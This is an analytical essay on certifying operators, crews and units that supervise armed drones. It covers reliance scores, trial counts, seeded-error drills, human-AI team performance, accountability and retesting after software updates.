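An operator who misses a drone's error may have trusted the drone too much, or she might have made the same mistake without it. Researchers distinguish the two by asking people for their own answer before showing them the machine's. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas for two scores based on this method. Both cover only cases where the person and the machine disagree at first and one of them is right. *Relative positive AI reliance* (RAIR) is how often the person switches to the machine's answer when the machine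 is right. *Relative positive self-reliance* (RSR) is how often the person keeps her own answer when she is right. Calibrated reliance requires a high score on both.

Suppose the examiner first shows Operator B the ten wrong targets without the drones' notices. She recognises nine as non-targets, including the eight she later stops, so her RSR is 8 out of 9, or 89 percent. In the ninth case, she abandons a correct judgement because the drone's notice contradicts it. In the tenth, she can't tell a lorry from a launcher even without the notice, so training about automation bias would not help.

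The drawback, as in the cadet study, is that the drone crew sees the machine's answer first. Reliance scores are therefore probably best for diagnosing why a candidate is weak, while the catch rate and the needless-stop rate determine whether she passes.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the research, found limited consensus on how to measure appropriate reliance, though RAIR, RSR and simple counts of over-reliance and under-reliance are common. An examiner can't replace the test with a questionnaire because, as the review also warns, people's stated trust in a system doesn't necessarily show whether they rely on it appropriately.

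People can score well at rejecting wrong advice from an AI and poorly at accepting correct advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. People adopted the AI's answer in only 34 percent of cases where it contradicted them and was right, but kept their own correct answer in 80 percent of cases where it contradicted them and was wrong. They mostly stuck to their first answer whether or not the AI was right, so a test that planted only AI errors would have given them good marks.

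The same paper shows by accident how much the choice of score matters. It compares giving people AI advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case independently and a second person breaks any tie. The tie-break procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. But its advantage came from the cases in which the AI was right. In the cases where the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than people who had received advice. The AI was right 77 percent of the time, so on a rough calculation the procedure loses its advantage once mistakes in the cases the AI gets wrong count about three times as much as mistakes in the other cases. A hospital might still prefer the procedure, but on this evidence a drone squadron that weights wrongful attacks ten times as heavily as other mistakes probably should not.

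### How many trials a claim needs

Operator B's 8 out of 10 is a weak basis for a certificate. If the ten errors were independent and representative of real ones, the 95 percent confidence interval for her true catch rate runs from about 44 to 97 percent. If she had caught 80 out of 100, the interval would be about 71 to 87 percent.

Showing that something almost never happens takes even more trials. Suppose a service wants to say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of a crew's engagements are wrongful. If the true rate were exactly 1 percent, the chance of completing n trials without an error would be 0.99 to the power n. That chance first drops below 5 percent at 299 trials, so the crew needs 299 trials without an error. If it makes one error, it needs 473 trials in total. Forty trials without an error rule out only error rates above about 7 percent at the same confidence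 level.

The same arithmetic applies to catching errors. An operator who catches all 29 seeded errors in a test has shown, at the same confidence, a catch rate of at least 90 percent. But the test is harsh, because an operator who really catches 95 percent of errors would have less than one chance in four of catching all 29. A shorter test would have to either fail too many good operators or pass too many poor ones.

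These figures are also the best case. Showing a candidate the same lorry 299 times tests only one scene. The mix of conditions also matters. Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming* gives the example of a machine with 90 percent accuracy that fails every time visibility is poor. This could happen if a tenth of the tests took place in fog, and the 90 percent figure would then be worthless to a crew working in fog. A service that wants to make a separate claim about performance in fog needs a separate set of trials in fog.

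Combat can't supply these numbers. Even if Patriot's eleven engagements in 2003 were independent trials, the two wrongful ones would be consistent with a true rate of wrongful engagement anywhere from about 2 to 52 percent.

### Why examiners need simulators and seeded errors

A good weapon makes few errors, so an operator might wait a very long time for the 29 she needs. If the drones send one notice a minute and one in a thousand is wrong, she would have to watch for about 480 hours. If the examiner plants errors so that one notice in twenty is wrong, she can finish in under ten hours.

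In a simulator, the examiner also knows what was really there. In another example from Brookings, software picks the wrong building for an air strike, but that building happens to contain enemy fighters too. The operators count the strike as a success and never learn of the error. An examiner running this case in a simulator would know which building was the intended target.

Frank Kendall, Secretary of the Air Force under President Biden, suggested something similar at a round table in July 2026. As Military Times paraphrased him, the service could monitor operators in intensive simulation to see how well they use their tools, what they decide and whether their interventions are necessary. The last measure amounts to a needless-stop rate, which makes his idea fairer to the machine than a test that counts only missed errors. He did not propose a pass mark or a certificate. He also said that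 once AI is better than a person at "deciding who to kill", commanders should let it do so, provided they are confident that it is better. By the arithmetic above, they would need hundreds of varied trials of the machine and of the people it would replace to be that confident.

In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) give the fullest description of seeded errors outside the military. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly plants a mistake in an AI system's output and sees whether the user notices. They compare this to the fake scam emails that companies send their own staff. In their medical example, software drafts doctors' emails to patients, and perhaps one draft in a thousand contains a planted error. The organisation decides what kind of mistake to plant, then assesses the risk, runs the drill, checks for harm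 and helps the users who failed.

Hunter and colleagues admit that drills can make users reject good advice or become anxious about being tricked, so they want a debriefing after each drill. They think some settings, such as nuclear command and control, are too dangerous for live drills and should use only a separate training environment. Armed drones probably belong in that group unless the weapon physically can't fire. Hunter and colleagues have not shown that the drills work, and propose testing them in a trial with about 150 medical students.

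### Where seeded errors go wrong

Planting errors in one notice out of twenty would change the behaviour of even an operator who never got bored. Operator B's best policy depends on how often the drones are wrong, because a slightly odd picture is more likely to indicate a mistake when mistakes are common. If she kept the same sensitivity and ten-to-one weights but only one notice in a thousand were wrong, the threshold that minimises harm would rise so far that she would catch only about 22 percent of the errors. Her 80 percent in the examination would be accurate but a poor guide to her performance in her first month on duty.

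Real people seem to shift in the same direction. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had participants look for tools in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. The drone crew has a different task but is also watching for something that almost never appears.

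Candidates also know they are being tested and that nobody will die. Hunter and colleagues describe a trade-off between realism and risk. A drill in a test setting is safer but less informative than an unannounced drill during normal work, which shows how people really behave. The Air Force's surprise evaluations are a compromise that drone units could copy in the simulator. But if crews know that the service also plants false notices on real missions, an operator might approve a real attack on a farm lorry because she thinks it is a drill.

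Examiners may also plant the wrong errors, because they tend to think of mistakes that a person would find plausible, while software can fail in ways that nobody would invent. A better source would be the drones' recorded mistakes from earlier tests, replayed with the original pictures. Some should be harder to spot than others, as Hunter and colleagues suggest, so that the examiner learns how bad an error must be before the candidate notices it.

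ARLIS's *Should you Rely on That AI?*, the report of a 2021 workshop at the University of Maryland on testing military AI, recommends testing in conditions that match those of use. It suggests collecting data in field exercises and, where possible, in the background while people work. For the drone crew, the examiner could run two tests. A short session with many errors would measure sensitivity, since it would provide enough cases for a usable estimate. Long, dull sessions with very few errors would show how far her threshold moves, but would produce few data points per person. A unit could pool the data to get a more reliable average, but might then overlook a dangerous individual.

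### Do people and machines do better together?

So far, the operator has had to do better than she would have by doing nothing. A service might also test whether the team does better than the machine or the person working alone. The standard earlier evidence on this is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly on decisions such as classifying images or reviews. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

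On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

In one set of experiments, an AI was 73 percent accurate both at recognising birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People scored 81 percent on the birds alone and 90 percent with the AI. They scored 55 percent on the reviews alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every answer it gave. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the machine.

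Newer evidence is mostly consistent with the older findings. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone, which might have meant that the losses were disappearing. An October 2026 update to that analysis by the same team, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), suggests they were not. The team used AI agents to find and combine 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier set. Combinations of person and machine beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35. Results were better where person and machine did different parts of the job, though the analysis can't show that dividing the work was the cause.

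Only 171 of the update's 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, and the researchers hand-checked samples of just 30 papers at each step. The update's studies of generative AI may also resemble target recognition less than the older image experiments do.

Training might improve how well people and AI perform together. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. In the typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice and without being told whether they had been right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, the human-AI combinations outperformed the better of the human or AI alone by 0.12, compared with a shortfall of 0.17 without feedback, but neither figure is clearly different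 from zero. The difference between conditions was larger when the AI also gave explanations. No study varied feedback experimentally, so the difference may have another cause. Still, most of these results describe beginners, and a simulator could give operators the feedback those beginners lacked.

The choice of score matters here as well. Operator A never intervenes, so her row in the table also shows how the drones perform without supervision. Operator B lowers their accuracy from 95 to 93 percent but reduces the harm they cause by two thirds, so an analysis of accuracy alone would show a loss. Vaccaro and colleagues note that many of their experiments used a single measure of accuracy, and that people may be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors. They say researchers should use scores that account for how serious each kind of error is.

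A person can still add very little. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, used signal detection theory to model a weapon that classifies targets under human supervision. They measured how much uncertainty about the operator's choice remains once the machine's decision is known. If the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, a rational operator mostly goes along with it, and her share of influence over the outcome falls below 20 percent. Her share rises again if she fears wrongful attacks much more than the designers did. The model assumes that she knows the machine's abilities exactly and has information of her own, which is too generous for most real operators.

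This evidence counts against testing the machine and the operator separately and then combining the certificates. The AI was equally accurate on the bird and hotel tasks, but people working with it did better than either alone on the bird task and worse than the AI alone on the hotel task. The separate scores would not have been enough to predict the team's 90 percent on the bird task. ARLIS recommends evaluating human and machine as one system for similar reasons, and the Brookings article warns that people and machines may behave differently once they interact.

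Separate tests of the drones and the operator are still worth running, on the same scenes as the joint test. The drones would first go through the scenes unsupervised. The operator would then judge the targets without the drones' notices, and finally the two would work together. The joint result should decide whether she passes, and the service would use the other two results to explain it. If the team does at least as much harm as the drones alone, the operator is not protecting anyone, even if she scored well by herself. The service would then have to change the screen, the warning time or the division of work before certifying her.

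## Who should hold the certificate: the operator, the crew or the unit

When a crew and its drones pass a joint test, the service has to decide whether to certify each operator, the crew as a whole, or the crew's squadron. Each choice leaves a gap that the others would cover. The US Army, which has certified tank and missile crews for decades, uses all three.

### Standards for each operator

Suppose a squadron has ten operators and each of them faces 20 seeded errors. Nine operators catch 19 errors each, or 95 percent, and the tenth catches 9, or 45 percent. The squadron catches 180 of 200 errors, or 90 percent, and may well pass. But the tenth operator accounts for 11 of the 20 misses, more than the other nine combined. When she is on watch, the drones' supervisor misses more than half of their errors.

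Twenty errors are enough to expose an operator that weak, but not to tell a good operator from a fairly good one. An operator who catches 85 percent of errors on average would catch 18 or more of the 20 about two times in five.

Staff turnover also makes a unit certificate less reliable. If four of the ten operators leave over the next year, the squadron keeps its certificate even though nobody has tested the four replacements. The four who left arrive at their next units with no record of their own, and their new commanders have to test them again or assume they are competent.

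A commander can also do more with an individual result. If one of ten operators misses errors mostly when two notices arrive together, she can practise those cases and supervise a single drone until she passes a retest. If the commander has only a failing squadron score, he has to choose between standing down all ten operators and letting all ten carry on.

The fourth argument is about responsibility. After a wrongful attack, investigators will want to know who was on watch, what skills that person had demonstrated, and who assigned them to the job. They can find this out quickly from individual records, whereas a squadron certificate would show only that the squadron met the standard on the day it was tested.

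There is little evidence that holding a personal certificate would make operators more careful. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested commercial pilots in simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on it. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with.

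### What a second operator adds

Two operators who each miss 20 percent of the drones' errors could make a very good crew or a mediocre one. If both check every notice independently and either may stop an attack, the crew misses an error only when both operators miss it, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time. If the second operator accepts whatever the first one decides, the crew misses close to 20 percent. If she checks half the notices and approves the rest without checking, it misses 12 percent.

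The rule for stopping an attack matters as well. Suppose each operator, working alone, also stops 6 percent of the right attacks:

| How the crew works | Wrong attacks missed | Right attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Both check, and either may stop the attack | 4% | 12% |
| Both check, and both must agree to stop it | 36% | 0.4% |
| The second operator defers to the first | About 20% | About 6% |
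| Each operator watches two of the four drones | 20% | 6% |

The operators' solo scores would be identical in all four cases, so testing them separately can't show which kind of crew they are. The last row is easy to overlook because splitting the drones is a natural way to cope with the workload. Only one of the two operators then checks each notice, though she may well miss less with only two drones to watch.

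The 4 percent figure is also right only if the two operators find different errors hard to spot. If the screen is so poor that 15 percent of the wrong notices look right to everyone, any pair using it will miss at least those. Software could be the extra checker, like the machine proxies Feldman and colleagues propose, but a proxy trained on the same pictures as the drones might make the same mistakes.

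An experiment with students suggests that independent checking can't be taken for granted. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, compared 48 pairs with 48 people working alone. The students kept a simulated aircraft on course while monitoring gauges and a map, and an automated aid prompted them when they needed to respond. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

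*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) compared individuals with pairs. Overall, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a partner made no significant difference to either figure.

The experiment was probably large enough to rule out fully independent checking. Someone who misses 31 percent of events alone should miss only about 10 percent with an equally good, independent partner, and a difference that large would have been hard to overlook with 48 crews of each kind. The experiment could have missed a smaller benefit. The set-up also made it easy to defer, because only the "pilot" could press the buttons, while the "co-pilot" had to solve 75 multiplication problems as well as watch the screen. A parallel NASA study found automation bias in two-person crews of real pilots, but it had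 no solo pilots for comparison.

Loafing may explain some of this. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

Learning about both kinds of error beforehand did help students reject wrong instructions. They followed 2.59 on average, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no clear difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one. No version of the training reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed. A lesson on automation bias might therefore help the drone crew reject a notice about a farm lorry, but not help them spot the families on the road whom the drones did not report.

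Newer research also shows that adding a person can make decisions worse under the wrong decision rule. In the tie-break procedure that Berger and colleagues tested, both people had to be right to correct a wrong answer from the AI, which helps explain why the procedure did poorly when the AI was wrong. A drone squadron would have the same problem if the second operator could overrule the first one's decision to stop.

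Rank can make deference worse. Most serious airline incidents between 2000 and 2020 happened while the captain was flying and the co-pilot was monitoring, although the two normally take turns flying. Researchers noticed the same pattern in the 1990s, and decades of crew coordination training have not removed it. Co-pilots may be slow to correct a captain, but captains may also take the controls more often in difficult conditions.

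### Fixed crews and interchangeable ones

A certificate for a named pair is the most direct way to approve how two people work together, but it's awkward to administer. A squadron with ten operators can form five fixed pairs, which means five joint tests, but when one operator falls ill, her partner can't work either. If the squadron mixes its operators freely, there are 45 possible pairs, more than it will have time to test.

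Armies have trouble keeping crews together even when they want to. In US Army units with M60A1 tanks, complete crews had typically been together for only one or two months.

In *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, which advises commanders of Army air-defence units, Hawley and Mares (2007) think crews learn best when the same people train together in realistic conditions, because members learn each other's jobs and can back each other up. But they cite Army aviation research in which training in crew coordination worked as well as keeping the same crews together. They conclude that strong individual skills plus teamwork training can make up for some of what a unit loses when it changes its crews.

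This makes interchangeable operators a reasonable default for the drones. Two operators who have learned the same words for "stop" and the same way to divide the screen should be easy to swap, unlike a working dog and its handler. Partners in fixed pairs may also stop checking each other after many quiet watches together.

An examiner can test for deference without testing every pair. She could give the candidate a partner, preferably someone senior, who is secretly working with the examiner. The partner looks at a wrong notice and confidently says it's fine. The candidate passes if she checks the picture herself and stops the attack. In another run, the partner is right and the candidate should let the attack proceed. Candidates will eventually hear about the trick, but that may be acceptable if it makes them suspect that a confident colleague could be wrong.

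### What the unit contributes

A crew relies on work that other people do before its watch begins. Planners choose the search area, intelligence staff mark the clinic on the map, maintainers load the software and keep the radio link working, and the commander sets the time limit. If the clinic moved last week and the map is a month old, both operators could check every notice carefully and still let a drone attack a vehicle parked outside the clinic's new location. In the Tornado shooting, part of the Patriot battery's communications equipment had not arrived, and examining the operators would not have revealed this.

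Units can also trust a machine too much. Kahn and colleagues point out that organisations, like individuals, sometimes favour a system's output despite evidence against it. A squadron might, for example, cut its night watch to one person because the drones have been right for months, which would be a bad decision even if every operator were certified.

To test the unit, an examiner could tell the intelligence staff an hour before launch that the clinic has moved. She would see whether the new location reaches the commander, the drones' map and the operators. She could also give the maintainers a drone with outdated software, or have headquarters withdraw permission to attack while the main radio is down. The unit could fail even if the operators did nothing unusual all day.

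### The Army's gunnery tables

The US Army already layers standards this way. Its manual for individual weapons requires soldiers to qualify individually before collective live-fire training, according to the bookseller Blackwell's synopsis. The Army's *DA Pam 350–38* (2012) also distinguished individual, crew and collective training with weapons.

Tank crews work through six stages, which the Army calls tables. Task & Purpose's *The Army is standardizing how armor crews train and shoot* lists them as a test of gunnery skills, simulations, a check that the crew is ready to train with live rounds, basic firing, practice and qualification. Crews must validate their skills twice a year.

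The U.S. Army's *Training Circular 3-20.31-120 Gunnery* (2025) describes a procedure that checks the tank's accuracy before testing the tank and crew together. In the live-fire accuracy check, the gunner aims with manual controls and fires with a manual device so that a flinch doesn't spoil the result. The drones would similarly run unsupervised before the joint test.

Before the 2025 changes, units could build qualification scenarios that barely met the minimum. Commanders may now choose little more than the order of the engagements, which ones take place at night, and which ones simulate a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. Each engagement has also become stricter in one way, because a crew must destroy every target to pass. Under an older system, destroying three out of four could be enough.

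Under the new scoring, a tank crew that destroys its targets fast enough no longer fails an engagement because someone gave a command out of sequence. That makes sense for a crew whose main job is to shoot quickly. But a drone crew that correctly stops an attack after a muddled exchange deserves a closer look, because the same confusion could let a wrong attack through next time.

Patriot is closer to the drone crew's job. Its programme has twelve tables, and Hawley and Mares describe how one battalion used them to prepare soldiers for air battles:

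- Tables I to IV covered the individual. New soldiers had to complete them within 90 days of joining the unit, pass every task for their position and fight in a low-intensity simulated air battle.
- Tables V to VIII covered the crew, with a deadline of 180 days and a battle of medium intensity.
- Tables IX to XII were advanced crew training, with a deadline of 270 days and a high-intensity battle.

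Patriot units also use the tables to certify whole batteries. According to the U.S. Army's *1-62 ADA completes gunnery certification*, a unit needs Table VIII to qualify for deployment. The U.S. Army's *ADA prepares for expeditionary force mission* lists scouting a site, setting up the equipment, establishing communications, maintenance and managing the air battle among the tasks covered, and adds that units usually certify twice a year. The U.S. Army's *Train as you Fight* reports that a battery in the Pacific completed Table XII, the top level, with complex air battles, hurried missile reloads and sudden changes of alert.

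The Army had individual, crew and unit standards for Patriot, but three levels don't help if the standard at each is too easy. The Army board that investigated the 2003 shootings called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained "to such a limited standard". Hawley and Mares explain that the board meant Table VIII, which people in the air-defence community described to them as a learner's permit. Crews certified at that level could handle an ordinary attack but might struggle when the radar picture was ambiguous.

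Part of the battalion's trouble was a lack of time, since its last deadline came after nine months. Hawley and Mares cite a rule of thumb that a beginner needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years, to become an entry-level expert in a complex job. Israel took at least 31 months to certify a Patriot control officer fully, and American air traffic controllers needed 28 to 40 months. The rule is rough, and supervising four drones may be easier than managing an air battle, but a drone service that promised full certification after a five-day course should have to explain why its job is so much simpler.

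Hawley and Mares also warn units against "rubber rulers", standards that stretch to fit the candidates. The U.S. Army's general training manual creates this risk by making commanders the primary trainers and having them set the standard. The 2025 tank rules limit a commander's influence over the test's content. For drone crews, outside examiners would help too.

### Certificates and scapegoats

Critics could object that an individual certificate gives the military someone convenient to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the moral and legal blame, even if they had little control over what went wrong. That blame would protect the machine and the people who designed and managed it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

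Her main example is the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off the backup pumps, and about a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but she criticizes the focus on them alone.

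Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors did not charge the company. The case against her had some basis, since a television programme had been streaming on her phone. But Uber had given one person the job of watching a car that mostly drove itself, a kind of task people do badly.

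A certificate could make this worse for the drone operator. After an attack on a farm lorry, her superiors could argue that she had passed the examination and so should have stopped it. Something similar happened to the tactical director whom an Army board wanted to reprimand over the F-18 shooting. The more impressive an operator's certificate looks, the easier it is to stop examining the screen, the software and the orders.

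The best reply is to certify the other people as well. A commander could be required to show that she can set sensible limits on area, targets and time before authorising an attack. The Army already plans to help units certify their leaders, and its revised gunnery publications will include checklists for building such programmes. The official who owns the system could sign a statement of the drones' known failures, the warning time they give, and the share of errors that competent crews caught in tests. If he left out that the drones often mistake pipes for rocket tubes, the omission could be traced to him.

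This reply is only partly right. Senior officers often have more influence over an inquiry than a sergeant does, and a certificate won't change that. But examination results can protect an operator as well as expose her to blame. If investigators replay the notice about the lorry to twenty other certified operators and twelve of them also let the attack proceed, it would be hard to argue that she was unusually careless. The service would have to keep the recordings and give her lawyer access to them, and neither would happen automatically.

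### What a certificate would prove in an inquiry

In a legal inquiry, the certificate would prove that the operator met a written standard on a given date, with a given version of the drones, and that a named official then allowed her to use them for specified tasks. American military law doesn't treat ineptitude as dereliction of duty. The official explanation gives the example of a recruit who tries hard but fails to qualify with a rifle. An operator who had never passed a test could argue more easily than a certified one that she was in a similar position. A commander who knowingly gave the drones to an uncertified crew would also find that decision harder to justify.

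The operator's certificate would not prove that she was careful on the night of the attack. She might have been exhausted, or an order from headquarters might have misled her. Nor would it prove that the drones worked properly or that the attack was lawful. Lawfulness depends largely on what the people who decided on the attack knew and did at the time. War crimes generally require intent and knowledge, so an honest mistake about a lorry would rarely be one, whether or not the operator was certified. Certification would also leave the state responsible for what its armed forces do.

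If an operator had no certificate, investigators would still have to establish that a lack of training contributed to the attack. She might have done everything right, and her certificate might be missing only because a clerk forgot to renew it.

### A scheme for the two-person crew

For the crew with the four drones, the service could combine five approvals:

| Who holds it | What it would allow | How to test it |
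|---|---|---|
| Each operator | Supervising a stated number of drones against stated targets and in stated surroundings | Alone, scored on catch rate and needless stops |
| Each operator, as a crew member | Working with any other certified operator | With several partners, including one who makes a confident mistake on purpose |
| The squadron | Sending crews on real missions | An exercise twice a year with planted faults, such as an outdated map |
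| The commander | Authorising attacks and assigning crews | A planning exercise that nobody can rescue by stopping the drones |
| The system owner | Supplying the drones to squadrons | An outside review of the test results and the list of known failures |

All five would have to be valid before a mission, and a high score in one could not make up for a failure in another. If the squadron fails its exercise because the map was wrong, it stops flying missions, but the operators keep their certificates and can join another squadron. If one operator fails, only she stands down, and her partner works with someone else.

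The joint test needs a pass mark that distinguishes independent checking from deference. With 50 seeded errors, two operators who each miss 20 percent would together miss about two if they check independently and about ten if one defers to the other. If the examiner allowed five misses, an independent pair would nearly always pass and a deferring pair would pass about one time in twenty. If notices arrive once a minute and one in twenty is wrong, 50 errors take nearly 17 hours, so the squadron would have to spread the test over several sessions. It could give each operator a different partner each time, which would also show whether she checks less beside a friend or a superior.

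In the ground station, either operator could stop an attack, and neither could overrule the other's stop without asking the commander. Both would look at the picture before either gave an opinion. If notices come too fast for both to look first, the crew should supervise fewer drones, or the service should accept that each notice gets only one check and set the pass mark for individuals accordingly.

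Two operators who have never worked together would spend half an hour in the simulator before their first watch, mainly to agree who looks at what and which word means stop. When the sergeant moves to another squadron, she keeps her two approvals and does a simulator session with each new partner. Her old squadron keeps its own approval, which should lapse early if most of the planners and intelligence staff who earned it have also left.

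## Renewing a certificate when the software or the mission changes

Suppose the sergeant passes her examinations in April, and in July the drones' manufacturer releases new software. She still supervises the same four drones, but they may now make different mistakes from the ones she learned to catch, and she earned her certificate by showing she could supervise them with the old software.

Pilots rarely have this problem because an aircraft type changes slowly. A fighter stalls at the same speed in autumn as it did in spring, so the Air Force can concentrate on whether its pilots' skills have faded.

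The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when training doesn't keep up with new software. Regulators let pilots of the older 737 fly it after a short computer course, without a simulator session. The course left out new software that could repeatedly push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing had wanted to keep the training short because simulator sessions cost airlines money. That is a good reason to let someone other than the manufacturer decide how much retraining an update requires.

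### Updates that improve the machine and hurt the team

An update can make a machine more accurate and still make the person using it do worse. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed this with an online game. Paid workers labelled boxes as defective or not, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting Marvin's answer earned a worker 4 cents if it was right and lost her 16 cents if it was wrong. She could instead ask for a perfect answer, which earned her nothing.

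Marvin was right 80 percent of the time, so a worker who always accepted its answer would break even. To make money, she had to learn which boxes Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares. The correct labels were random, so workers could not become good at judging the boxes without Marvin.

Each worker saw 150 boxes. Halfway through, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 percent. For some workers, the updated Marvin made only some of its old mistakes, for example failing on small blue squares instead of all blue squares, and their results improved. For others, Marvin began to fail on boxes it had previously got right. These workers did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn its weaknesses again.

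The worst-case loss can be calculated from the pay rates, though it is not a result from the experiment. A worker who knows exactly when to trust the old Marvin earns 320 cents per hundred boxes. If all the new errors fall on boxes she used to trust, and she keeps her old habits, she accepts 80 answers, of which 65 are right and 15 wrong, and earns 20 cents.

Workers in the game found out after every box whether they had been right. A drone crew may not learn for days that it let a drone attack a farm lorry, so it would probably adjust to new software more slowly. But the crew could have a briefing and practice before the software arrived.

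Bansal and colleagues also checked whether ordinary retraining produces this kind of update. They trained simple models on 200 examples to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, and then trained new ones on 5,000 examples. They measured each update's *compatibility score*:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

All six new models performed better overall, but they failed on 24 to 60 percent of the cases the old models had gotten right (compatibility scores of 76 to 40 percent). A routine software release changes a model less than a 25-fold increase in training data does, so the share for the drones would probably be smaller.

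Developers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty during training for every mistake on a case that the old version got right. In these tests, a moderate penalty improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, while a heavy one made the new model noticeably less accurate. If the loss is too great, Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* recommends explaining to users how the model has changed. A service could put a minimum compatibility score in the drones' contract to give the manufacturer a reason to limit how much operator retraining its updates require.

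Later work tried to tailor updates to individual users. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) reports an average improvement of about 13 percent in one comparison, but the results varied widely between simulated users. Tailored updates would be hard to use in a squadron, where two operators share the same drones and crews change often.

### A renewal rule

No armed force appears to have published a rule for renewing an operator's certificate after a software update. The rule described here is illustrative, although parts of it draw on existing procedures for testing the machine.

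The service would start by classifying the update. A patch that only changes the radio's encryption does not affect the operator's job, but a new screen layout or a shorter warning time changes it directly, even if the drones find targets exactly as before. Any change to how the drones recognise or choose targets would require a comparison of the old and new versions, however minor the developer considers it.

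The developer's opinion isn't enough because small changes can have large effects. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) notes that a slight change to the data or training process can significantly alter a model's behaviour. The Department of Defense's manual on operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), warns that training on the same data twice can produce different models. It also tells testers to consider the effects of compressing a model to fit other hardware. Moving the same software to a smaller drone should therefore count as an update.

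Testers would next run the old and new versions through the same recorded scenes, without an operator. The Department of Defense manual calls for an independent set of test data that developers never see and that grows over time. Such a set would work well here, because a manufacturer that knew the scenes could train the drones to pass the test.

Fixed scenes make the comparison fair, but they can miss new weaknesses. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, machine-learning systems often react chaotically to small changes in their input. A drone that recognises a lorry in one recording might miss it if the sun were slightly lower. Testers should therefore vary the light and the angle, and add scenes from recent missions.

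Suppose the July update improves vehicle recognition but adds errors at dusk. In 1,000 scenes, the testers might find the following:

| Scenes | Old version's errors | New version's errors | Errors the old version did not make |
|---|---|---|---|
| 850 by day | 51 | 17 | 4 |
| 150 at dusk | 9 | 24 | 18 |
| All 1,000 | 60 | 41 | 22 |

The new version makes fewer errors overall, and its compatibility score is 918 out of 940, or 98 percent, but at dusk the score falls to 87 percent. The old version failed in 6 percent of scenes both by day and at dusk, while the new one fails in 2 percent by day and 16 percent at dusk. An operator who keeps her old habits will therefore trust the new version too much at dusk.

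The kind of error also matters. Of the 41 old errors the update corrects, 35 might be missed targets and six wrongful attacks. Of its 22 new errors, six might be missed targets and 16 wrongful attacks. The update would then cause 29 fewer missed targets but ten more wrongful attacks. If a wrongful attack counts ten times as much as a missed target, the more accurate version does 71 points more harm before an operator intervenes. The service would have to decide whether to reject the update or install it and forbid attacks at dusk.

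If the service does want to use the new version at dusk, it has three ways to prepare the operators:

- A briefing is enough if the drones make fewer errors in the same conditions as before and the operator's job is unchanged.
- A short test on the differences is better if the errors have moved to conditions that she can recognise.
- She should requalify fully if her job has changed substantially, for example because the warning time has fallen from 20 seconds to eight.

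If the new errors follow no pattern that people can recognise, more training may not help, and the service should keep the old version.

The dusk update calls for the short test. The sergeant would study pictures of the new errors and then judge 60 dusk notices, 12 of them wrong. To pass, she might have to stop at least eight of the wrong attacks and no more than six of the right ones. An operator who catches 80 percent of dusk errors would stop at least eight about 93 percent of the time, while one who hasn't adjusted and catches only 40 percent would do so about 6 percent of the time. Until she passes, she could supervise the new version by day.

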